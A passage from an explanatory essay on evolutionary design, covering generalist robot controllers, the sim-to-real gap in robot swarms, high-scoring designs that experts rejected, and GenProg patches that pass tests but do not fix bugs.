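A robot's body can change too, for example when a leg is damaged. In *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations*, Triebold and Yaman (2024) evolved controllers in simulation for a pole-balancing cart, two kinds of two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. Each search used a set of 1, 16, 25, 49 or 64 bodies, which differed in features such as the lengths of the upper and lower legs. The controllers received no information about which body they were driving.

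To save computation, Triebold and Yaman tested the candidates in each generation on one body, switched to another body for the next generation, and tested only the best candidate on every body. For one of the two-legged walkers, with 23 candidates and 64 bodies, this took 23 + 64 = 87 trials per generation instead of 23 × 64 = 1,472. Their method got better results with about 170,000 trials than testing every candidate on every body did with about 290,000.

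On some tasks, generalists scored much lower than specialists. On the four-legged robot's standard body, controllers evolved for that body alone had a median score of 1,482, while those evolved on 64 bodies had a median of 562, which is 62% lower. For one of the two-legged walkers, the average fell 65%, from 2,420 to 843. The cart's controllers kept the maximum median score on the standard body however many bodies the search had used. The trade-off between specialists and generalists therefore depends on the task, and may be negligible on an easy one.

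The gains also varied. On a common set of test bodies, the four-legged robot's specialist controllers could handle 14 adequately, while its generalists could handle 112. The cart's specialists handled 37% of the test bodies and its generalists 69%. The two-legged walker that lost 65% could handle fewer than 30 even with generalist controllers, so generalism seems a poor trade-off for that robot.

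Triebold and Yaman also report scores on bodies close to those used in the search. For the four-legged robot, the specialists scored 588 and the generalists 1,998. The set of nearby test bodies grew with the set used in the search, so these scores come from different tests, and the counts on the common set are a better way to compare the two groups.

A generalist sometimes consisted of several controllers. When a search stopped improving, the program removed the bodies on which the current controller did much worse than average and evolved another controller for them. With 64 bodies, this produced an average of 2.3 controllers for the four-legged robot and 2.5 and 3.1 for the two-legged ones. Each controller needs no information about the body, but something still has to choose which controller to run. A spacecraft that stores several circuits for different temperatures also needs a way to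 choose between them.

The order of the bodies also mattered. In tests on the cart and one of the walkers, changing the body in small, regular steps gave the best results, and a random walk that could make larger jumps gave the worst. This somewhat weakens the case for random conditions, although varying starting positions may have different effects from varying leg lengths.

Triebold and Yaman suggest that generalist controllers could help narrow the reality gap. This is plausible, since Jakobi's controllers transferred to real robots after evolving in a simulator that kept changing. But Triebold and Yaman did not test their controllers on hardware, and their simulated changes affected all the legs equally, whereas an accident is more likely to damage one leg.

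### Whether evolution strategies find less sensitive controllers

Both studies used xNES, which belongs to a family of methods called evolution strategies. These methods evolve a probability distribution from which they draw candidates. In a simple version with a fixed spread, the search keeps a central set of parameters *θ*, such as the connection strengths of a neural network. It tests many randomly altered copies and moves the centre towards the better ones. In effect, it tries to maximise

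*J*(*θ*) = E over *ε* of *f*(*θ* + *σε*),

where *ε* is a random vector and *σ* sets the size of the changes. A controller that fails when its parameters change slightly gets a low *J*, even if its own fitness *f*(*θ*) is high. This is the mean objective from the amplifier example, applied to the controller's parameters instead of the temperature.

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017), by Lehman, Chen, Clune and Stanley, compared controllers of similar performance for a simulated walking humanoid. Those produced by an evolution strategy were much more robust to random changes in their parameters than those produced by TRPO, a widely used gradient method that improves a single set of parameters by estimating which small changes will raise its score.

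The evolution strategy's controllers were also much more robust than those from a genetic algorithm, so this result does not show that evolutionary search in general finds less sensitive controllers than gradient methods. Their robustness more likely comes from the way an evolution strategy scores a whole neighbourhood of parameters at once. A genetic algorithm favours robust parameters only indirectly, through the survival of mutated copies, and Thompson found that effect to be small except in a problem he had designed to produce it.

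*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that evolution strategies become equivalent to finite differences as the number of parameters grows. Finite differences is an older way of estimating a gradient by changing the parameters slightly and recording how the score changes. If *σ* is small enough, both methods approximate the ordinary gradient, and the paper argues that evolution strategies are unlikely to succeed for any other reason.

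The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Lehman and colleagues contrasted evolution strategies with finite differences that use tiny changes, while the later paper compares the two methods at the same *σ*. The changes can be large even when *σ* is small, because their length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. With 10,000 parameters and a *σ* of 0.02, a typical change has a length of about 2. The humanoid's robustness may therefore come from the size of the changes, in which case finite differences with equally large changes should produce it too.

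A robot controller's parameters normally stay fixed once it is installed, so robustness to parameter changes is useful mainly if it comes with robustness to changes in the world. Pagliuca and Nolfi say that these are different kinds of robustness but may occur together, and cite a study of yeast in which genes gave similar protection against mutations and environmental changes. In their experiments, xNES and CMA-ES outperformed both methods that evolve individual sets of parameters on all three tasks. But xNES and CMA-ES also estimate the gradient of fitness, which alone could explain their advantage. A more direct test would run equally fit controllers, some sensitive to parameter changes and some not, on unfamiliar ground or on a real robot.

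## Robots designed by evolution and by people

Jakobi's experiments showed that an evolved controller can transfer from a simulator to a real robot, but not whether a hand-written controller would have transferred better. Mauro Birattari's group at the Université libre de Bruxelles compared the two using robot swarms, in which many identical robots run the same program without a leader. Swarms are hard to program by hand because the score depends on the whole group, while the program only controls how each robot responds to what it senses nearby.

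Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014), in *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, gave the same five tasks to two automatic methods and to human experts. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015), in *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, repeated part of the experiment with a third automatic method.

### Five ways to program a swarm

Every method had to program 20 e-pucks, two-wheeled robots 7 cm across that sense obstacles, light, the shade of the floor and other robots within 70 cm.

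EvoStick evolves a neural network with 50 adjustable parameters that connects 24 sensor inputs directly to the two wheels. In each generation it tests 100 networks in ten simulated runs each, keeps the best 20 and replaces the other 80 with mutated copies of them. Its budget of 200,000 simulated runs allows about 200 generations.

AutoMoDe is a family of methods that assemble controllers from twelve ready-made modules. Six are behaviours: explore, stop, move towards or away from light, and move towards or away from other robots. The other six are conditions for switching behaviour, such as reaching a black floor or having many neighbours. A controller can have up to four behaviours, each with up to four transitions to other behaviours. In one example, a robot moves towards its neighbours until it reaches a black floor, where it stops. It then has a 25% chance of setting off again every tenth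 of a second, so it pauses for about 0.4 seconds on average.

The first version, Vanilla, generates random combinations of modules and drops the poor ones as test results accumulate, but never alters the survivors. Chocolate repeats this process, each time generating new combinations close to the survivors. Chocolate therefore varies, scores and keeps designs much as EvoStick does, though the two methods differ mainly in what they vary.

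The human experts were five PhD students with about two years' experience in swarm robotics, who also co-authored the papers. Each wrote one controller freely for one task and built another from Vanilla's modules for a different task, with four hours for each. They could watch the swarm in the simulator and see its score, but could not try the controller on robots.

| Method | Who or what designs | What it can build |
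|---|---|---|
| EvoStick | Evolutionary search | Neural network |
| Vanilla | Random sampling and elimination | Combinations of the twelve modules |
| Chocolate | Repeated sampling near the survivors | Combinations of the twelve modules |
| U-Human | A person | Any program in C++ |
| C-Human | A person | Combinations of the twelve modules |

Each expert also invented one of the tasks, knowing little about how the automatic methods worked, and nobody had to solve their own task. The tasks were therefore unlikely to favour any method.

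### Results on the real robots

The researchers loaded each controller onto the robots without changes and ran it ten times for two minutes. A ceiling camera tracked the robots, and a program computed the score from their positions. The 2014 experiment gave these results:

| Task | What counted | Result on the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Robots inside a three-walled shelter, added up over the run | C-Human and Vanilla did best |
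| Network | Area covered by the largest connected group at the end | C-Human and EvoStick did best |
| Coverage | Average distance from a point in the arena to the nearest robot outside the forbidden areas | All within a few centimetres |
| Square and circle | How evenly robots covered a white square and the edge of a black circle | EvoStick did significantly worse than the rest |
| Gathering | Robots on a black circle, added up over the run | Vanilla did slightly better than both human methods and significantly better than EvoStick |

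In four of its ten runs on the square and circle, EvoStick's swarm left one shape without any robots. Across all five tasks, C-Human ranked significantly above Vanilla, which ranked significantly above both EvoStick and U-Human.

The reality gap affected EvoStick most on three of the tasks, but it also affected the freely written programs. According to Francesca and colleagues, these programs scored well in simulation but were not effective on the robots. The network task was an exception, because the evolved network did well on it, while Vanilla and U-Human lost performance on the robots.

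Each method produced only one controller per task, and all ten runs tested that same controller. The significance tests are therefore good evidence that these controllers differed, but weaker evidence about the methods, because another expert, or another run of EvoStick, might have produced a much better or worse controller for the same task.

In the 2015 experiment, Chocolate ranked significantly above both Vanilla and C-Human over the same five tasks. It clearly beat C-Human on the shelter and gathering tasks and roughly matched it on the network and coverage tasks. The group left out EvoStick and U-Human because they had done worse in the earlier experiment.

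This second experiment was also an unplanned robustness test. The robots, batteries and lamps had aged, and the group had updated the robots' software and rebuilt the arena elsewhere. They reran the old Vanilla and C-Human controllers unchanged. On the shelter task, Vanilla's controller had crossed the reality gap satisfactorily in 2014, but this time its scores on the robots differed significantly from those in simulation. C-Human's controller crossed it well both times. Francesca and colleagues do not analyse this change, so the cause could be the hardware or the small number of runs. Still, one successful transfer to real robots evidently doesn't guarantee another, even in the same laboratory.

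### Nine evolutionary methods and a random walk

EvoStick is a basic method, so a more advanced search might have done better. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tested nine ways of evolving neural networks, including EvoStick, versions of CMA-ES and xNES, and versions of NEAT, which evolves the network's connections as well as their strengths. For comparison, they also tested Chocolate and a random walk, in which each robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random time and drives on.

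The experiments again used 20 e-pucks, this time on five missions: gathering on one of two black areas, moving to a home area, carrying imaginary food to a nest, entering a shelter and passing through a gate in the right direction. Each method designed ten controllers for each mission, which makes 450 evolved networks and removes the main weakness of the earlier experiments. All the methods used the standard precautions of noise in the simulator and random starting positions.

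In simulation, all nine evolutionary methods did significantly better than the random walk and about as well as Chocolate, or in some cases better. On the physical robots, all nine did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk. The few differences among the nine in simulation also disappeared on the robots, so choosing between them by their simulated performance would not have helped.

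In simulation, robots slid along walls and past one another, but real robots tended to get stuck, and clusters formed against the walls. The simulated robots moved in orderly circles, whereas some of the real ones followed squashed, irregular paths, probably because their sensors and motors differed slightly. A search can overfit to peculiar features like these.

Hasselmann and colleagues argue that the simulator was reasonably accurate because the random walk scored about the same in both settings. This is only partly convincing, since a random walk hardly uses the robot's sensors and could score the same even if the simulator modelled neighbour detection badly. Chocolate's good results are better evidence, because its controllers used the same sensors as the networks and still worked.

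### A reality gap between two simulators

In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, Ligot and Birattari tested the intuitive idea that controllers fail on robots because the real world is more complicated than the simulator. They designed controllers in one simulation model, A, and tested them in another, B, which they call a pseudo-reality. According to *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms*, which uses the same approach, the two models differ in how much noise affects the sensors and wheels and how often messages between robots get lost.

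Performance fell in model B even though it was no more complex than model A, so a mismatch between the two models was enough to cause the drop. For EvoStick on a foraging task, the drop was very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 2.69 × 10⁻⁶⁷).

Ligot and Birattari had chosen B by trial and error to reproduce the results seen on robots, so its agreement with those results was expected. They therefore repeated the test with many models drawn at random from around A, and performance still fell. *Modular automatic design of collective behaviors for robots endowed with local communication* reports a similar pattern for robots that can signal to one another. A modular method called Gianduja lost less performance in the pseudo-reality than EvoCom, which evolves neural networks.

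A sterner test is whether B predicts results on real robots that played no part in choosing it. Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, covering 45 missions. For each one they compared the score predicted by a simulation with the score on the robots, using

error = ((predicted score − real score) / real score)².

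The median errors were:

| Origin of controller | Predicted by model A, used for the design | Predicted by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved neural networks | almost 26 | 1 |
| Automatic assembly from modules | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Human designers | 0.08 | 0.06 |

An error of 26 means the prediction was off by about five times the real score. For example, if a real swarm collected 10 objects, the simulator might have predicted 61. With an error of 0.1, it might have predicted about 13.

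The researchers also used models A and B to predict which controller in each of 43,520 pairs would do better on the robots. Model A was right 47% of the time, which is worse than chance, and model B 54%. When the two controllers came from different families, such as an evolved network and a modular design, A was right 51% of the time and B 67%. Birattari's group calls it a rank inversion when one controller wins in simulation and the other wins in reality, a term used in *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* (2018).

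Ligot and Birattari tested whether B, which had predicted real performance better than A, was also better for designing controllers. They used EvoStick and Chocolate to design controllers in A and B for two missions, and ran the 80 resulting controllers on robots. EvoStick's controllers lost 81% of their simulated score when designed in A and 86% when designed in B. Chocolate's lost 29% and 25%. So B was no closer to reality than A. It had predicted real performance better because the controllers had not been designed in it, and it lost that advantage when it was used for design.

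### Whether a smaller design space explains the difference

Birattari's group attributes these results to overfitting, a problem in machine learning that affects flexible models more. A neural network can produce a wide range of movements, including some that work only because simulated robots slide along walls. Controllers made of twelve fixed modules can produce far fewer movements, so the search has less opportunity to exploit such features of the simulation. The restriction may exclude the best possible controller, but Francesca and colleagues argue that the gain in reliability outweighs this drawback.

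Much of the evidence fits this. With the same simulators and the same number of simulated runs, Chocolate lost much less performance on the robots than the evolved networks did. People's designs also did better on the robots when they had to use the modules, although the simulator was the same.

But the size of the design space can't be the whole explanation. The simplest networks Hasselmann and colleagues tested had 50 adjustable connections, and those with an extra layer had about 350. If more flexibility always meant more overfitting, the larger networks should have lost clearly more performance on the robots, but all nine methods ended up performing about equally. A full-sized modular controller also isn't obviously simpler than EvoStick's network. It has four behaviours and sixteen transitions, and each transition needs a condition, a destination and usually a number, which makes about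 50 choices in total.

The content of the modules probably matters as much as their small number. People wrote them, and five of the six behaviours include a way of avoiding obstacles. Combining them can produce a robot that explores at a poor moment, but not one whose way of exploring depends on sliding along a wall. An evolved network has to develop obstacle avoidance from nothing, in the simulator. Comparing the handwritten modules with twelve modules evolved in simulation, which would restrict the search just as much, would help to separate the effect of the modules' content from the effect of their number.

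The number of attempts may matter too. A person writing in C++ has at least as much freedom as a neural network, yet simulation predicted the human designs in the large collection about as well as the modular ones. (The human designs probably include some that people built from modules, which would improve the group's average.) A person can try only a few versions in four hours, whereas EvoStick tests thousands and keeps whatever scores highest. A flexible design space may do little harm until a search explores it intensively. Hasselmann and colleagues mention stopping the search early, a remedy that fits this account, but they say it needs more research.

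### Judgement or building blocks

The experts working with modules did better than Vanilla, which sampled combinations of the same modules at random, so their judgement helped. But Chocolate, which used a better search on the same modules, did better than the experts. Without the modules, the experts did significantly worse than Vanilla, so most of their advantage over evolved networks seems to have come from the modules.

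Practice may explain part of the modules' advantage. Each expert worked freely on the first day and with the modules on the second, when they knew the simulator and the type of task better. Different experts used the two methods on each task, so differences in skill may also have affected the comparison. Neither problem affects the comparison between Vanilla and EvoStick, where the modules also gave better results.

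People also used their judgement when they made the modules, deciding in advance which behaviours would be useful to a swarm of e-pucks and writing them without a particular mission in mind. Every controller built from the modules, including Chocolate's, benefited from this work.

The experiment also gives some evidence for Francesca and colleagues' conclusion that experts find it difficult to foresee whether a controller will work in reality. The experts watched their swarms in the simulator, which showed them much more than the single score available to EvoStick, but their freely written programs still did badly on the robots. Francesca and colleagues do not report asking the experts to predict how each controller would do. They do say that they had expected free programming to give the best results, and that the experts were especially surprised when it did not.

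### People's robots as a starting point for evolution

An evolutionary search can also start from people's designs. In *EvoRobogami*, Huang, Howard and colleagues (2022) asked 13 students with some experience of robot design to create simulated walking robots, which they used as the starting point for a search. The robots had two to six legs, and the designer chose the shape and size of the body and legs. The body automatically determined how the robot walked, so there was no controller to evolve.

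There were three terrains: flat ground, regular bumps, and a lopsided valley with one vertical wall and one sloping at 45 degrees. A robot walked for 30 simulated seconds, and its fitness was

*f* = Δ*x* − 0.5 |Δ*y*|,

where Δ*x* is the distance forward and Δ*y* the distance to the side. A robot that moved 8 units forward and drifted 2 sideways would score 7. Each student could revise a design ten times per terrain, and saw the robot walk and its score after each attempt.

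The search was MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity method. It sorted robots into a grid of 400 cells according to body length and how much the legs differed in length, and kept the best robot in each cell. Every search began with 30 robots, of which 0, 5, 15, 25 or all 30 were the students' best designs and the rest were random. Each mixture had ten searches per terrain, and each search tested about 60,000 new robots. The table compares the students' best robot with the average best robot from two of the mixtures:

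| Terrain | Best student design | Search from 30 random robots | Search from 25 student designs and 5 random robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 11.96 | 12.19 | 17.29 |
| Bumps | 9.20 | 10.68 | 13.89 |
| Valley | 3.14 | 13.45 | 10.84 |

On flat ground, the students' best robot almost matched the typical result of a search that started from random robots, although the students had tested fewer than 150 designs in total. Starting the search from the students' designs raised the final score by 42% on flat ground and by 30% on the bumps, but lowered it by 19% in the valley, where their designs were poor. The average over all 400 cells also rose from 6.50 to 8.09 on flat ground and from 5.79 to 6.25 on the bumps, but fell from 6.52 to 5.83 in the valley.

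The valley results contradict Huang and colleagues' conclusion that human designs help in all cases. The evidence better supports their narrower conclusion that human designs help when people understand the problem. The students' robots were mostly symmetrical, so in the asymmetrical valley they concentrated the search in an unpromising region. Including some random robots was useful even on flat ground, where starting with 30 student designs gave a significantly lower average over the grid than starting with 25.

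None of these scores measures robustness. Huang and colleagues scored every robot on the terrain for which it had evolved, in the same simulator and from the same starting point, and left physical tests to future work. A robot with a higher score on flat ground may walk well almost anywhere, or it may fall over at the first bump. They could have checked with little extra work by running the finished flat-ground robots on the bumps, since the simulator already contained both terrains.

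## High-scoring designs that experts rejected

The students in the walking-robot experiment contributed designs before the search began, but people can also reject what a search has produced. Researchers seldom publish these rejections, because they usually correct the score, run the search again and report only the second result. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) gathered some for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* by asking researchers on mailing lists for first-hand accounts. They received 90 submissions and published 32.

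The stories in the collection were chosen for being surprising, so they don't give an error rate for experts or evaluators. The collection would leave out an expert who correctly rejected a dull design, as well as one who wrongly rejected a good design that nobody then tested. For software repairs, researchers have measured how accurate human reviewers are. The collected stories do show why particular experts objected, and a few sound designs that surprised experts are enough to show that surprise alone doesn't make a design unreliable.

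### A lens system 23 metres long

The 1990 International Lens Design Conference set its participants a puzzle called the monochromatic quartet. They had to arrange four lenses of ordinary glass to focus light of a single colour, with a combined focal length of 10 cm. The score was the size of the blur the lenses made of a distant point, averaged over three angles. Each lens had to be at least 2 mm thick, but the rules set no upper limit on size. The 11 best entries belonged to just two families, and the organisers concluded that these were apparently the best possible.

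*Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2007) reports an evolved system with a blur of 0.00167 mm, 23% less than the best human entry's 0.00218 mm. The evolved system was 23 metres long. Lehman and colleagues say that one lens was over 20 metres thick and that the system won by a factor of two, but the original figures do not support the factor of two.

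This lens system was physically possible, since light follows the same law of refraction in thick and thin lenses, but experts rejected it because nobody could realistically make or use it. Any optical engineer knows that a lens with a 10 cm focal length has to fit into some instrument, but the score measured only image quality.

The conference had deliberately set no size limit, and the human designers had used that freedom too. Beaulieu, Gagné and Parizeau (2002), in *Lens System Design and Re-Engineering with Evolutionary Algorithms*, report that the best human entry included a lens nearly 22 cm thick. In their own search, they capped each thickness and gap at 25 cm. The best result was about 59 cm long, and after a second search had adjusted it, its blur was 34% smaller than that of the best human entry. The two projects measured blur with different software, so the comparison with the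 23-metre system is rough, but the size limit apparently did not reduce image quality.

### A lens that was hard to manufacture

The same group also evolved a lens system for an imaging problem that a client had brought to the National Optics Institute (INO). INO's experts had spent about 40 hours on a five-lens system that just met the specification. The evolved system also had five lenses and produced about half as much blur.

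Thibault, Gagné and colleagues (2005), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*, compared the two systems as an optical designer would. They noticed that the evolved lenses were uneven in form, that the last two were quite thick, and that light bent less smoothly on its way through. They then simulated manufacturing errors, such as a lens 0.1 mm too thick or 0.1 mm off centre, and generated 20 random copies of each design:

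| Effect of manufacturing errors | Human design | Evolved design |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in blur from the most harmful single error | 109% | 1,500% |
| Average increase with all errors together | 300% | 850% |
| Increase in the worst copy | 500% | 1,900% |
| Blur that 90% of copies should stay below | 32 µm | 63 µm |
| Blur that 50% of copies should stay below | 25 µm | 34 µm |

Like the narrow dip in Kruisselbrink's example, the evolved design was better than the human design as drawn but worse in the copies, which were simulated rather than built. There were only 20 copies of each design, so the 90% figures depend on the two or three worst. But the average increases differ so much that the human design was very probably more robust.

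Thibault and colleagues were not surprised, because the shape of a lens and the way it bends light strongly affect how precisely it has to be made. They say shape is hard to quantify and has more to do with the designer's "personal feeling". In this case, an expert's sense that a design looked wrong matched a real weakness, and the reason for the match was known. The evidence would be stronger if someone had written down a prediction before the simulation.

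The search had no information about manufacturing errors, and Thibault and colleagues suggest adding them to the score, as the ST5 antenna team did. Another option is to leave the final choice to people. *Lens-descriptor guided evolutionary algorithm for optimization of complex optical systems* (Antonov, Tukker and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for many different lenses of similar quality, because the alternatives matter for later engineering decisions.

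### Carbon atoms in the same place

William Punch worked with physicists to search for a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, like the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The search looked for arrangements with low energy according to a well-vetted model, supplied by the physicists, of the forces between carbon atoms. It got an excellent score by putting all the atoms at a single point.

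Lehman and colleagues do not give the formula, but a simple example shows how such a score could arise. Each of the 60 atoms in a buckyball is bonded to three neighbours, which makes 60 × 3 / 2 = 90 bonds. Suppose a model correctly lowers the energy by one unit for each bonded pair, but nobody has checked it at distances far shorter than a bond. If it still subtracts one unit there, 60 atoms at the same point count as 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 bonded pairs, and their total energy is almost 20 times as far below zero as the buckyball's.

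The physicists knew that atoms repel each other strongly at very short distances, but they had probably never needed the model to cover that case, because nobody would propose a structure with atoms so close together. They objected that the result was physically impossible, so no test under other conditions could have made it acceptable. They patched the model, but the next search produced a result that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

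This is the least documented case. Lehman and colleagues cite no paper for it, so the account relies on the memories of the people involved, and perhaps only those of one side.

### An underground map that no geologist would accept

Geophysicists set off small explosions and record the echoes to work out which rocks lie below, but different rocks can produce the same echo. If sound travels at 2 km per second, an echo from a layer 2 km down returns after two seconds. An echo from a layer 3 km down also takes two seconds if sound travels at 3 km per second. Recording at several distances from the explosion rules out many of these alternatives, because the echoes from one layer should line up when corrected using the right speeds.

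Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues used a standard criterion, based on how well the waves align, as the fitness function. The search found underground layouts that met this criterion almost perfectly but showed chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. An expert who saw them said that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could take them for a solution. The original paper, *Evolutionary Algorithms as fitness function debuggers*, by Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues (1999), calls such results physically absurd.

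The expert knew what rock formations usually look like, but the criterion was based only on the echoes. *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification*, also about seismic surveys, says that experts rely on common-sense assumptions that the search has to be given explicitly. Duquet and Schoenauer (2008) later added one such assumption, that the speed of sound increases with depth, in *Automatic wave-equation migration velocity inversion using multiobjective evolutionary algorithms*.

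Of the four rejections in the collection, this one comes closest to being based on unfamiliarity alone. A jumble of rocks is possible, unlike overlapping atoms, and Lehman and colleagues mention no drilling to check what was there. But unfamiliarity is better evidence against an underground map than against a design. Engineers can build an antenna with an inexplicable shape and measure whether it works. An underground map is a claim about rocks that already exist, and if two maps explain the echoes equally well, the one that resembles known geology is more likely to be true.

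### A swimmer powered by arithmetic errors

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, along with the networks that controlled their joints. When he selected for swimming, some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds.

They gained their speed from the way the simulator calculated motion. It advanced time in small steps using the Euler method, which assumes that speed and force stay constant until the next step. For a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, this assumption adds energy at every step. If *x* is the position, *v* the velocity, *h* the length of a step and *ω* is 2π times the number of swings per second, one step gives

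new *x* = *x* + *hv*, new *v* = *v* − *hω*²*x*.

The energy is proportional to *v*² + *ω*²*x*². Substituting the new values shows that each step multiplies it by 1 + (*hω*)². If each step lasts a hundredth of a second (an invented figure), a part that swings once a second gains about 0.4% per step, while one that swings five times a second gains about 10%. After a tenth of a second, the slow part has 4% more energy than it started with, and the fast one has more than two and a half times as much. Rapid twitching therefore gave a creature energy that its muscles had not supplied.

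Sims rejected the swimmers because he knew their motion was physically impossible. The simulator was supposed to conserve energy but did not, and a real machine copied from one of the swimmers would presumably have twitched without going anywhere. After he corrected such errors, other creatures evolved that moved in interesting ways without breaking physical laws. His web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, mentions a video that includes outtakes of creatures cheating in unexpected ways. Later researchers had similar trouble with off-the-shelf physics engines. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which describes a new version of Sims's system, warns of their deficiencies.

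Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, tried to evolve creatures that could jump and scored each one by how high its lowest block rose. Some of the scores suggested a nearly tenfold improvement. When he watched the creatures, he saw tall poles with heavy heads that toppled over, swinging the foot up into the air. The simulated physics was correct, but the creatures were falling rather than jumping. Seeing this took no great expertise, but someone had to watch them.

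### Surprising results that held up

In two of the stories, researchers became suspicious because a score seemed too good, but only one of the scores came from a real error. Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied so much force that the number was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, as a three-digit counter goes from 999 to 000. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

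Babak Hodjat was evolving rules for a multiplexer, a device that picks one of several input signals and passes it on. The search returned a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. He expected to find a bug in the scoring, but his team tested the solution on every possible input and it was always right. It could use so few rules because it also relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

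Feldt and Hodjat had much the same reason for suspicion, and it took a closer check to tell a false result from a true one. Hodjat's surprise still pointed to a weakness in his rules. They were correct for all inputs, but they relied on one program's order of evaluation and might well fail in another program, much as Thompson's circuit relied on its chip.

Lehman and colleagues class the multiplexer as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations, along with several others whose robustness is uncertain. In one experiment, small self-copying programs had to follow a trail of food that they could sense only directly beneath them, so the researchers expected every program to step past the end. One program avoided this by counting its steps and stopping at the right number, but a fixed count would presumably fail on a trail of a different length. In another experiment, Antoine Cully and his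 colleagues asked for a six-legged robot that walked without its feet touching the ground, which they thought impossible. The search found a robot that turned over and walked on its elbows. This gait broke no rule or physical law, but the robot was simulated.

Two of the stories give evidence from the physical world. Professional designers had told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even a table. He evolved several, scoring them on criteria such as having a flat top and staying upright under a load. Someone built one, and it had been in use for nearly two decades when the collection was published. The designers were wrong about what a search could produce, but they had not judged this particular table.

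The other story directly compares an odd design with a conventional one. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers on small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. In the textbook solution, each of two light sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side, which turns the robot towards the light. Many of the evolved robots moved differently, some spinning in off-centre loops that gradually carried them to the light.

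Spinning still worked at high motor speeds, when the textbook robot could not correct its course quickly enough. The spinning robots were also less sensitive to hardware differences between robots and less likely to get stuck in corners. An engineer who rejected them for their wasteful route would have kept the less robust design. Lehman and colleagues give no figures for these advantages and do not explain the tolerance of hardware differences. They say the search found spinning because a wide range of connection strengths produces it, whereas the textbook solution needs a delicate balance. That may also explain the tolerance, since a slightly weak motor has much the same effect as a slightly altered connection.

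## Software repairs that pass the tests and fail inspection

Software repair offers better evidence of how often experts and evaluators are wrong than the collected stories do. The search looks for a patch, a set of changes to a program's code meant to remove a bug. The evaluator is a test suite, a collection of inputs with a check on how the program handles each one. Researchers have judged hundreds of these patches by whether they actually fixed the program. Most of this work dates from 2009 to 2019, before language models took over the task.

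### How GenProg evolves a patch

*GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) describes the best-known system for repairing software by evolutionary search. The system starts with a faulty program, a few tests that the program passes and at least one that it fails because of the bug. Each candidate is an altered copy of the program. A mutation deletes a statement, inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or swaps two statements. Crossover combines the first part of one candidate with the second part of another.

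GenProg never writes new code or edits the inside of an expression. It is based on the assumption that a programmer who forgot a check in one place has probably written it correctly in another. One example is nullhttpd, a small web server that used the length a visitor gave for incoming data without checking it, so an attacker could crash the server by giving a negative length. Another part of the program did check the length, and the evolved patch sent the data through that part instead.

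In the experiments, the fitness was

*F* = (passed tests that the original program also passed) + 10 × (passed tests that it failed).

A candidate that did not compile scored zero. GenProg's search kept 40 candidates, ran for at most ten generations at each of two settings and stopped at the first candidate that passed every test. GenProg then removed every change that did not affect any test result, which left patches averaging about five lines.

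To save time, GenProg concentrates its mutations on statements that only the failing test reaches. An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A cash machine should refuse customers who ask for more than their balance, but the programmer typed "≥" instead of ">", so nobody can withdraw their last pound:

1. Read the amount.
2. If the amount ≥ the balance, go to line 3. Otherwise go to line 4.
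3. Refuse and stop.
4. Pay out the amount and subtract it from the balance.

Two tests each try a withdrawal from an account holding £100. The program passes the test that withdraws £30 and fails the one that withdraws £100. Only the failing test reaches line 3, so the search makes most of its mutations there. Deleting line 3 raises the fitness from 1 to 11, the maximum, and the search stops, even though the machine will now pay out £500 to someone with £100.

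The right repair changes one symbol in line 2, but GenProg can make that change only if it finds a correct comparison elsewhere to copy. A third test, in which a request for £500 should be refused, would have exposed the deletion, which would then have scored 11 out of 12.

Similarly, when the tests for nullhttpd included no request that sent data to the server, GenProg produced a patch that disabled all such requests. With that test added, it found a patch that kept them. Le Goues and colleagues thought the first patch was not unreasonable as a quick fix, and safer than some common responses to an attack.

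They also ran held-out tests on three of their patches. Each patched program received 100,000 random requests, and none failed a request that it had handled before the patch. The patches also stopped ten variations of each original attack, so they were not specific to one input.

But the random requests were a weak test for lost features. One of the three patches, for the PHP interpreter, disabled the replacement of single characters in text. Le Goues and colleagues learned this by reading the patch, yet the random requests revealed no new failures. The patch also had little effect on a day's recorded traffic to a room-booking site, partly because many of the site's replacements involved longer strings or rarely ran.

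### Running the tests again

GenProg's reputation owed much to a larger trial on 105 defects in eight open-source programs totalling 5.1 million lines of code. SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014) reports that GenProg repaired 55 of the defects, at an average cost of $7.32 per repair.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, downloaded the 414 patches behind this result and ran the tests again. They called a patch plausible if the program then gave the right output on every test, and correct if it really repaired the defect. They also examined patches from RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which searches in a fixed order:

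| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Plausible and equivalent to one deletion | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
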